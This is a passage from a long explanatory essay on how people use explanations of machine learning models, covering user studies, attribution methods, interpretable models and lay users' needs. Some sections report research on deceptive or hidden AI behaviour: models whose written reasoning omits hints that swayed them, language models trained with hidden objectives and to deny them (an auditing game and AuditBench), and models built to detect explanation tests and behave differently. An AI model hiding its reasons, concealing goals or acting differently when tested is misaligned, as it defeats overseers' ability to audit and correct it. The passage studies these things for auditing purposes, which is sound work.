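The survey probably understates how well data scientists do at work. Participants couldn't explore the model themselves, and they spent about 44 minutes on data that most of them had presumably never used. An engineer who has worked on her bank's loan records for a year is more likely to know that a spike is wrong. Participants with more machine learning experience also read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

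Results from other studies are mixed. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several in which people misused or over-trusted such tools. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), however, most of the ten practitioners successfully used a different tool to answer questions about a model, though they struggled with some of the background concepts. That paper recommends that every tool include a well-designed tutorial. But Kaur et al. did provide a tutorial, so a standard one may not be enough.

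### Finding a flaw that nobody has mentioned

Even an engineer who reads a heatmap correctly needs it to show her something she didn't already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by deliberately building flawed models. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image from a child before puberty, so the model learned to rely on the tag. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

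The researchers confirmed each flaw by adding the tag, stripes or blur to new images. They counted a model as flawed if this moved more than 85 per cent of the images into the category associated with the planted signal, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10 per cent. They therefore knew what a faithful explanation should show, which engineers working with a real model usually don't.

Four heatmap methods highlighted the tag in the same image both when the model was flawed and when it was sound. The table compares each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two heatmaps are identical, and two unrelated photographs score almost 0.

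| Heatmap method | Hands, flawed model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag about as much whether or not the model used it, so an engineer could learn almost nothing from a highlighted tag about whether her model relied on it. The same doubt applies to the heatmaps of the COVID-19 models, which makes the marker swap the stronger evidence in that study.

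An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at images without one, where a heatmap has no tag to highlight. The researchers compared the heatmaps of flawed and sound models on such images and concluded that the methods would not reveal the flaw. Their figures don't clearly support this, because for three of the four methods the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar. But an engineer normally has no sound copy of the model to compare with.

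The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had a warning that the model might rely on something irrelevant. These are the median ratings for the flawed model:

| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
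|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Training images that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for how much the model relied on named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations became more cautious, but their typical rating was the midpoint of the scale, which would be unlikely to stop a hospital from buying the model. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. Someone has to name a concept, such as "hospital tag", before it can be scored, so that method helps an engineer confirm a suspicion she already has. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

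*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some post hoc explanations may help detect unknown flaws. But it evaluates the explanation methods rather than how people use them, and Kaur and colleagues' participants often missed information that was on the screen.

### Two explanations for one prediction

An engineer can run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. For example, one method had shown a bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan, while another had shown it counting against refusal.

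The researchers measured how often six explanation methods disagreed. On a model that sorted news stories by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words appeared in both lists at the same rank. On photographs, two methods agreed well when they scored whole regions, but methods that scored single pixels could disagree almost completely. Disagreement was usually at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression.

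Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right, because they may measure different things. Suppose a bank's model adds 2 points to an applicant's score for each year in the same job and subtracts 20 for each missed payment. One applicant has 15 years in her job and no missed payments, while the average applicant has five years and half a missed payment. One method measures how much her score would change if each input rose by one, and ranks missed payments first. Another measures how much each input contributes to the difference between her score and the average. Her extra years account for 20 points and her clean record for 10, so this method ranks years in the job first. Both rankings describe the model correctly, but the bank would mislead her if it presented one as the other.

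Most practitioners didn't choose between explanations on that basis. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, participants cited the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they favoured the explanation that better matched their intuition. An engineer who chooses by intuition will tend to reject surprising explanations, including the one showing that the model treats asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

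Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to resolve them, and only two tried to measure faithfulness. Fourteen people are too few to represent the profession. Even the two who tried to measure faithfulness may not have had a firm answer, because *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares the available measures and finds that they also disagree with one another.

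*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare engineers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are strongly correlated. For example, urea and creatinine levels in the blood are correlated, so one version of a kidney model may rely on urea and the next, equally accurate, on creatinine. A ranking that is faithful to each version has to change between them. To stay the same, it must either be wrong about one version or leave the two inputs unranked.

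### A biased model with innocent explanations

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could deliberately deceive an engineer who uses these tools. LIME and SHAP both alter a case many times and record how the model's output changes. Many of the altered cases look unlike any real person. The researchers built models that treated real cases one way and artificial-looking cases another, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

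Some of these models decided real cases purely by race, but the standard versions of LIME and SHAP failed to flag race as an important input. A regulator who relied on those explanations could have approved a discriminatory model.

She could still have caught the model by comparing its decisions for each racial group, because it had to discriminate on real cases to serve its purpose. The experiment is therefore a strong reason not to accept a supplier's explanations as proof of fairness. It is not evidence that suppliers do this, and attributions can mislead even when everyone is honest.

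### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Suppose an attribution gives an applicant's income +10 points. It is tempting to conclude that a higher income would raise her score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that engineers can't safely draw such conclusions from a large class of methods. The theorem covers any method with two properties:

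- It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between this case's output and the average output for a set of comparison cases.
- It is linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often take as a reason to trust them. The theorem also assumes that the model could be highly flexible, as neural networks can be, and that some comparison cases differ greatly from the applicant.

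An invented example with one input, income, shows how the proof works. The applicant earns €30,000, and the two comparison cases are people who earn €10,000 and €60,000.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 30 | 70 |
| €29,000 | 59 | 61 |
| €30,000 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| €31,000 | 61 | 59 |
| €60,000 | 70 | 30 |

Models A and B both give the applicant 60 points and the comparison cases an average of 50. Income is the only input, so an attribution method that satisfies completeness must assign it the whole difference, +10, in both models. But a pay rise would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. An engineer who sees only the +10 can't tell which model produced it.

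The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in an input, there are two models that respond in those ways and receive the same attribution. Suppose an engineer uses the attribution to judge whether raising an input raises or lowers the score. Let a be the success rate she can count on when the true answer is "raises", whatever the model, and b the rate she can count on when it is "lowers". Then

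a + b ≤ 1

She could get a total of 1 by tossing a coin. The same limit applies if she wants to know whether the model responds to an input at all, so an attribution of zero for a watermark on an X-ray doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

This result concerns guarantees, and attributions could still be useful on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real neural networks by changing inputs slightly and checking the attributions against the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, where each case is a row of named values, some cruder methods did better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, though those tests concerned single pixels, which engineers rarely ask about.

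Some uses fall outside the theorem. Attributions describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes at one point, is reliable for very small changes to the input. Most importantly, an engineer who wants to know how a pay rise would change the model's output can enter the higher income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach once the question is clear.

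### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks engineers should avoid the problem altogether by building interpretable models. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, it would amount to the same calculation, and nobody would need the original.
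2. Some explanations will therefore be wrong about what the model did, and the people relying on them often can't tell which.
3. On tabular data with meaningful columns, an interpretable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. So organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

There is good evidence that interpretable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones. In Kaur and colleagues' exercise, the additive model had a test accuracy of 0.907 and the opaque one 0.904. Krishna and colleagues trained logistic regression and a neural network on two public datasets. Both models were right 84 per cent of the time on data about criminal defendants. On German loan records, logistic regression was right 74 per cent of the time and the network 70 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance with 200 test cases. The pneumonia models gave a similar result.

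*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and says it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque model. It adds that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable one. A bank that hasn't tried can't know that an interpretable model would be less accurate.

The first step of Rudin's argument is hard to dispute, but an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be right about the part it describes, as a street map can be right about streets without showing the trees. For one X-ray model, "Swapping this marker raised the predicted risk" was true and useful, even though it left out nearly everything else the model computed. Rudin's argument is strongest when somebody needs the complete reasons for a decision, and weaker when an engineer wants the answer to one question.

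Images and text raise another difficulty, because a single pixel or letter has no fixed meaning that a curve could show. Rudin suggests computer vision as an area where interpretable models could replace opaque ones, so she doesn't regard the difficulty as permanent. But no one has an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does, so a hospital that wants a language model to summarise its records must accept an opaque system or do without.

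People can also misread a transparent model. The participant who said the spike at 38 "makes sense" was using an additive model, and Kaur and colleagues cite earlier research in which too much detail about a model made people more likely to follow its mistakes. In their own survey, however, people using the additive model read the graphs more accurately and with less effort than people using SHAP, and were more suspicious of the model when the graphs were wrong. It therefore makes more sense to train people to read transparent models than to choose an opaque one because readers make mistakes.

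Rudin's advice seems right as a default for a bank with twenty columns of data about each applicant. The bank should build the interpretable model first and ask anyone who proposes an opaque one to show how much better it is. For X-rays and language models, engineers mostly still have to use imperfect explanations. The COVID-19 study suggests using them to find ideas worth testing, as the researchers did with heatmaps.

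### When a language model explains itself

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. These written steps are also output from the model, and they don't necessarily describe the calculation that produced the answer. They look like the ideal explanation because they are in plain words and come from the model itself.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. The model's written explanation described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The answer was right and that method works, but the network hadn't used it.

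*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. A doctor whose typed opinion swayed the model might therefore see no sign of that influence in the reasoning.

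The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so a reader can't treat length as a sign of honesty. But a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. Later in 2025, the research organisation METR tested hints too complicated to use without working through them, and found that the written reasoning nearly always showed their use. Engineers may therefore learn more from written reasoning when the task is hard enough to require it. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

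### Searching for a planted flaw

Engineers also want to know whether tools that look inside a language model help them find hidden problems. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early test in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective. They had given the model documents describing 52 invented quirks of its automatic grader, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, and three of them found the hidden objective.

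Some of the successful investigators used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many patterns that people can try to label. But they could also search the training data, which included the documents about the grader, so the contest can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, allows a better comparison. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools for questioning the models. The most effective of these used a second language model to write many varied questions.

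Some tools also produced good evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent reach the right conclusion. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had the same trouble with graphs. The result is less encouraging about internal access than the 2025 audit, but the two aren't directly comparable. The investigator in *AuditBench* was an AI agent instead of a team of specialists, and tools that ask questions have an advantage when a behaviour shows up readily in conversation.

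### A working rule

An engineer can still use an explanation she doesn't fully trust. She should treat it as a hypothesis, change the input or the part of the model it points to, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

Suppose a tool reports that a bank's model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode. If that is true, swapping postcodes between applicants should change many decisions. The engineer takes 1,000 old applications, swaps only the postcodes, and finds that 180 decisions change. She then swaps an input that the tool rated as unimportant, and 12 decisions change. She needs the second test because a fragile model's decisions might change whichever input she swapped.

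If only 10 decisions had changed after she swapped the postcodes, the tool might have been wrong, or another input, such as the branch where the person applied, might have been acting as a proxy for the postcode. She can test for a proxy by swapping both inputs together. She can also remove both inputs, refit the model, and check whether the applicants she expected to be affected now get different decisions.

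To test a language model's written reasoning, an engineer can remove a fact it cites and ask the question again several times. If the answer stays the same, that fact probably wasn't decisive. She should also try adding or removing details that the reasoning never mentions, as Chen and colleagues did with hints.

The rule tests only for problems that somebody already suspects, so engineers still need results by group, data from elsewhere and colleagues who know the field. Altered cases can also be unrealistic. A swap might produce a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job, and the model's response to her would be poor evidence of how it treats real applicants. A model like the ones Slack and colleagues built could also use such unrealistic cases to detect the test. An engineer who suspects deliberate deception should rely most on the model's decisions about real people with unaltered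 records.

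## How do the needs of lay users differ from those of engineers?

An engineer who doubts an explanation of a loan decision can test it by altering 1,000 old applications and running the model again, while the applicant whom the bank refused can't run the model at all. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the other, even if it describes the model correctly.

| | Main question | What they can change | Time available | What counts as success |
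|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How does the model behave over many cases, and why? | The data, the model, the threshold | Days or months | Fewer and less harmful mistakes on future cases |
| Decision-maker | Should I follow the advice in this case? | This decision | Often a minute or two | A right decision that she can defend |
| Lay user | Can I rely on this answer? | What they ask, and what they do next | Usually a few minutes | Acting on right answers and not on wrong ones |
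| Affected person | Why did this happen, and what can I do? | Some of their circumstances, or the decision itself if they can challenge it | Perhaps weeks, often with a deadline | Getting a mistake corrected, or knowing what to do next |

A cardiologist with no training in machine learning may know far more about hearts than anyone who built her software, but not know what an AUC of 0.85 measures. Most of the clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested likewise seem not to have used the clues in the heatmaps. An engineer, by contrast, may see at once that a model assigns a lower risk to patients with asthma, but not know that a doctor would find this alarming.

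Decision-makers also have to answer to other people. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, discuss a prototype that helps physicians read chest X-rays. Its designers found that physicians often wanted a justification instead of an explanation of the software, meaning information from outside the image that supports the diagnosis, such as the patient's history or a similar X-ray with a different diagnosis. This may be what a doctor needs to defend her decision, but it doesn't help an engineer, because the diagnosis can be well supported even if the model based it on the left/right marker on the image.

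### Who receives explanations in practice

The best-known evidence comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), a study based on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations of individual predictions. Most of those explanations went to engineers, who used them to check and debug models.

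The researchers list eight of these uses. In five, the explanations went to engineers. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, who had to make decisions or judge risks. None went to the people the decisions were about. One organisation produced counterfactual explanations for a model concerned with access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. These explanations show what would have had to be different for the decision to change. They could be very useful to an affected person, but they also went to engineers.

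The organisations had reasons for keeping explanations internal. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, partly because the models had learned patterns with no causal basis. Some explanations were too slow to compute while a customer waited, and some might have let outsiders reconstruct private data. Many organisations also hadn't decided what an explanation was for. One research scientist said senior managers strongly encouraged explaining the model, but this sometimes became a formality.

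The survey was not representative. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that promotes good practice, and about half were academic or non-profit, so they may have been more interested in explanations than the average company.

Later studies have mostly examined what people want from explanations and have not measured again who receives them. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with people who build news recommendation systems, still relies on Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that engineers mainly use explanations for debugging. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) found that developers and end users had different priorities for explanations that trace a prediction back to the training data. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025)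 describes a large experiment in which developers struggled to design meaningful explanations for end users. If a rule requires explanations, developers may therefore write documents that only other developers can use.

The finding is probably out of date in one respect, because lay users of language models now get reasons with many answers, even when they don't ask for them. Those reasons are easy to read but may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

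### What people ask when they can ask anything

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people without AI training choose the questions. Each of the 24 participants considered either an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, which Austria's public employment agency had developed but never used, or a wristband that detects when an older person falls. Such a system might affect some of the participants, including job-seekers and retired people. Others, such as job counsellors and care workers, might have to work with it.

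Participants had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could question a researcher for two 15-minute periods. In the second period, they also had a list of questions that AI practitioners had supplied for an earlier study.

| What the questions were about | Number |
|---|---|
| How the system works, including its inputs, errors and limits | 187 |
| How people and organisations would use it | 89 |
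| Why someone wants it, who is responsible and what would follow | 69 |
| The data behind it | 43 |

About two-fifths of the participants' questions were about use and purpose, and the practitioners' list included no questions of these kinds. The share would probably have been larger without the list, since participants asked many of the technical questions and most of the questions about data only after seeing it. An engineer who wrote an information sheet by answering other engineers' questions would therefore leave out much of what the participants wanted to know.

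The employment algorithm used logistic regression, so an engineer could have read its whole calculation. But a job-seeker couldn't have learned from the calculation what the agency hoped to achieve, or whether there was a right of appeal. One counsellor wanted to know whether conversations with job-seekers would still matter, because some people open up only at the third or fourth meeting.

Technical facts also mattered when someone explained them in plain words. Another counsellor asked what "regional labor market" meant in the list of inputs. The researcher explained that it described how many jobs were available, but also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor called that "quite discriminatory", recognising a possible proxy without needing the term.

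The answers didn't make most participants feel that they understood the system better. Four reported more understanding afterwards and six reported less, while nine became more confident in their vote. A lower rating isn't necessarily bad, since one job-seeker said the conversation had made them realise how little they understood, which may have corrected a mistaken belief. High ratings are harder to interpret, as one retired participant explained theirs by mentioning television programmes about AI. Asking people whether they understand a system is therefore a poor way to test an explanation.

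These participants were deciding as voters whether a system should exist. Someone the system has just turned down would probably ask less about its purpose and more about their own case. Participants asked only six questions about how the system would handle a particular example, though several wanted to know how it would assess them.

### Loan officers and data scientists at one bank

*Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) compared engineers with decision-makers in four workshops, two with six loan officers and two with six data scientists, all from the same Italian bank. Each group examined 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications, with 26 details about each, and discussed how to tell whether the decisions were fair.

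The loan officers mostly thought about individuals. They wanted to know whether this applicant could afford this loan, and whether the bank would treat her the same if she wanted money for a car or health care. One had worked in a small town and valued the "soft information" that comes from knowing a customer. The data scientists preferred to compare groups, using measures like those in the Amsterdam case. They were wary of comparing individuals, and one asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?"

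Both concerns are reasonable, and a bank could satisfy either one while failing the other. It might approve equal shares of men and women but refuse many people who could easily have repaid. Or each decision might look sensible to the officer who made it, even though foreigners did much worse overall than citizens with similar finances.

Even so, the researchers found the two groups' needs "surprisingly similar". Both wanted to see how the inputs were related, look at the original records and compare similar applications with different outcomes. They built a prototype with these functions and tested it with eight loan officers and nine data scientists in one-hour sessions. All the data scientists and six of the loan officers said they would use the tool for comparing applications. The two groups rated the prototype about equally useful.

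That doesn't quite show that one tool suits everybody, because the two groups used different versions. Data scientists could choose among five fairness measures, while loan officers had only one and couldn't select the prediction model. The loan officers needed more help with vocabulary, and five of the eight had trouble with the word "target", which means the outcome a model predicts. The data scientists also wanted more explanation, especially of how to calculate and apply the fairness measures.

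The study involved one bank, few people and an unfinished tool, and it recorded what participants said they would do. It also left out loan applicants, who have no use for a tool that compares 1,000 other people's finances. The bank couldn't let applicants see those finances either.

### What an everyday explanation is like

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and related fields to find out how people explain things to one another. He argues that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own idea of a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay user will find helpful. Three of his conclusions are especially relevant here.

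People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the first. In Miller's simplified example, software labels a picture of an animal as a spider. If someone asks why it isn't a beetle, the answer is that it has eight legs and beetles have six. If the software labels another picture as a fly, the number of legs can't explain why it isn't a beetle, because both have six. The answer is then the number of eyes.

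People also tend to explain an event by choosing one or two causes that are unusual or that somebody could have controlled. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger required both faulty seals and oxygen in the air, but people don't mention the oxygen because it is present at every launch.

Finally, an explanation is part of a conversation, in which the listener can ask further questions. A good explainer answers the question she asked, leaves out what she already knows, and avoids words she doesn't know.

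A complete attribution chart, with a bar for each input, does none of this. For example, suppose Anna's bank adds up points for four inputs and lends to anyone with at least 65. Anna has 60. Her colleague Bea, who joined the firm in the same month on the same salary, has 67 and got her loan.

| | Average applicant | Anna | Bea | Anna minus average | Anna minus Bea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 30 | +10 | 0 |
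| Years in the job | 18 | 4 | 4 | −14 | 0 |
| Repayment history | 20 | 18 | 18 | −2 | 0 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 8 | 15 | −4 | −7 |
| Total | 70 | 60 | 67 | −10 | −7 |

A standard attribution compares Anna with the average applicant, so the longest bar on her chart is for her short time in the job. That is correct, but she wants to know why she was refused when Bea wasn't, which is entirely because of her debt. The bank can't discuss Bea's finances, but it could tell Anna that an applicant with the same income and job but somewhat less debt would have got the loan.

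A real chart might have 20 bars, and Anna would have to work out which of them mattered. She already knows that she started her job last year, but she may not know that the bank counts the unused limit on her credit card as debt. She couldn't learn that from a bar labelled "existing debts". She also couldn't learn from the chart whether cancelling the card would help, which might be her next question.

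Some direct evidence suggests that such charts do little to help lay people. Schmude and colleagues describe Bertrand and colleagues' study of a robotic financial adviser, in which SHAP explanations neither improved users' understanding nor helped them trust the advice appropriately. Explanations that people can explore interactively may not solve the problem either. They improved lay people's understanding in a study about university admissions, but a later study about car insurance didn't find the same benefit.

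The engineer should keep the full chart. A model may misuse an input that barely affects Anna's result but ruins another applicant's chances, and an engineer who sees only the two main reasons for each decision could miss the error for years.

### When a simple explanation misleads

People find simple explanations satisfying, which can lead them to accept wrong ones. Miller describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people explained a patient's symptoms by choosing either a single disease that caused all of them or several separate diseases. Many chose the single disease even when the figures they were given made the combination more likely. Clearer information about the probabilities weakened this preference, but people still needed the combination to be much more likely before they chose it.

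A bank can take advantage of the same preference without writing anything false in its letter. Suppose another applicant, Carla, has 50 points, and the bank cites her debts as the reason for refusing her. She spends a year paying them off and gains 7 points. The bank refuses her again, because 57 is still below 65. The letter named a real cause but led her to think that removing it would be enough.

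Miller notes that if the aim is to win someone's trust, a convincing explanation might work better than one that is more likely to be true. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) recommends that explanations for end consumers be high-level and presented in a way that "garners their trust". Winning trust is the wrong aim, because a person who trusts a bad system more is worse off, and the organisation that writes the explanation often gains from being trusted. Anna and her bank also have different interests, since the bank may mainly want her not to complain.

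Some evidence favours longer explanations. In an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, which Miller also describes, people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct and complete they were. Those whose explanations were both correct and complete understood the system most accurately, though reading the explanations took more effort. An applicant needs to understand accurately only the part of a system that concerns her, but she should be able to find out what a short explanation leaves out.

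One solution is to start with a short answer and offer more on request. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023), in *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that users of recommendation systems preferred explanations in non-technical language, tailored to them, with extra information available on demand. The users also wanted to know how the system used their personal data.

The bank can test the short version of the letter before sending it by asking 50 people to read it and say whether Carla would get the loan if she paid off her debts. If most say yes, the letter is misleading, even if they find it clear. The engineers can find the correct answer by running the model with her debts removed.

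### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

A lay user often has only a text box, with no letter to interpret. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026, tested how people manage with a text box. In the study, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name possible conditions and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right answers.

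Some participants could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

- The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. They chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent.
- People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent.
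- The control group did better at naming conditions, at about 47 per cent, and about equally well at choosing the level of care.

People did no better with a language model than with their usual sources, and they did worse at naming conditions, so there was no human augmentation, let alone synergy.

The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or a little more, well below the 95 per cent they achieved with the full description. Part of this drop came from incomplete opening messages, which contained only some of the important facts in 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined.

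Participants also often left the relevant condition out of their final answer, even when the model had named it. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were right, so people had to choose between them without the knowledge to do it. Small differences in wording mattered too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

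A doctor describing a sudden, severe headache to the model would know that "sudden" is the most important word. A patient may type only that the pain is very bad. He lacks the medical knowledge to supply the right facts or judge the reply, and an explanation of how the model works would not give him that knowledge. The system would help him more by asking whether the pain came on suddenly, then telling him plainly how soon to see someone.

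Testing a medical chatbot only on simulated patients can miss this problem and make the chatbot seem much more helpful than it is. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition about 61 per cent of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

Much better models have since replaced the three in the study, and a newer one may ask more questions or give clearer advice. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to today's systems. But a higher score on complete, well-written cases is not evidence that the conversations have improved, because the older models already scored 95 per cent at naming the conditions in such cases.

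### Should designers start from groups or from tasks?

Needs differ within each group, which a table with four rows doesn't show. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* cites research in which engineers needed different explanations depending on their background and goals. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cites a survey by Chazette and Schneider in which software users wanted different kinds of explanation, and control over when they received them.

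The kind of system can matter as much as the group. In the study by Schmude and colleagues, 28 of the 31 questions about system inputs were about the employment algorithm, while 30 of the 31 questions about practical operation, such as charging and waterproofing, were about the wristband. All the participants were AI novices, so a designer who knew only that would have had little idea what information to prepare.

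People also move between groups. A radiologist is a decision-maker at work, a lay user when she asks a chatbot about her tax return, and an affected person when her insurer refuses a claim.

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by starting from what a person is trying to do. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, reviewed 222 papers and sorted their approaches by the questions a user might ask. Researchers used "transparent" and "explainable" almost interchangeably but assumed very different purposes. Some wanted to help people use a system better, some to help them correct its errors, and others to help them challenge its fairness. Knowing which of these a person wants to do helps a designer much more than knowing only that the person is a lay user.

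The groups are still useful as a first guess, because a person's role largely determines her tasks and her power to act. A designer who considered only office workers' tasks might also forget the applicant, as the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed mostly did. Two people with the same task may also need it described in different words.

At work, a data scientist at the bank wants to know how the model treats thousands of applicants. If she applied for a loan herself and the software recommended refusal, she would need answers to the same questions as Anna: why it did so, whether the bank has her debts right, and what she could do before the house she wants is sold. Her training would let her read a longer answer than Anna could.

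## What explanation is owed to a person affected by a decision?

Someone refused a bank loan may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different answer next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) separate these three aims and suggest choosing an explanation by which aim it is meant to serve.

Suppose a bank calculates

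score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 4. Dora earns €30,000 and has one missed payment on her record. Her score is 6 − 3 = 3, so the bank refuses her.

| Dora's aim | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Understand the decision | Software scored her on her income and payment record, and she had 3 points when she needed 4 |
| Contest it | Which payment she is supposed to have missed, who reported it, what rule the bank applied, and who can change the decision |
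| Get a different one next time | Which changes within her power would be enough, and how long the bank will stand by that answer |

The date of the missed payment does not affect Dora's score, because the model only counts missed payments. A complete account of the calculation would therefore leave it out. But Dora needs the date to find the bank statement that shows she paid. If she did miss the payment, the date is of little use to her, and she needs to know how much more she would have to earn.

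She might also accept every figure but object to the rule, for example because she missed the payment while in hospital. If she suspects that the bank discriminates, she needs results for thousands of other applicants, which an explanation of her own case does not contain.

Even an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person affected can't use it to contest, correct or object to anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale with identifying this general problem in 2017.

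### The nearest case with a different answer

A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest set of inputs for which the model would have given the outcome the person wanted. Dora's could be, "If your income had been €35,000, the bank would have approved your loan." Her score would then have been 7 − 3 = 4. Engineers can produce one for a neural network too, because they only have to try different inputs and check the outputs.

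"Nearest" requires a way to compare a change in income with a change in missed payments. One distance that Wachter and colleagues used is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

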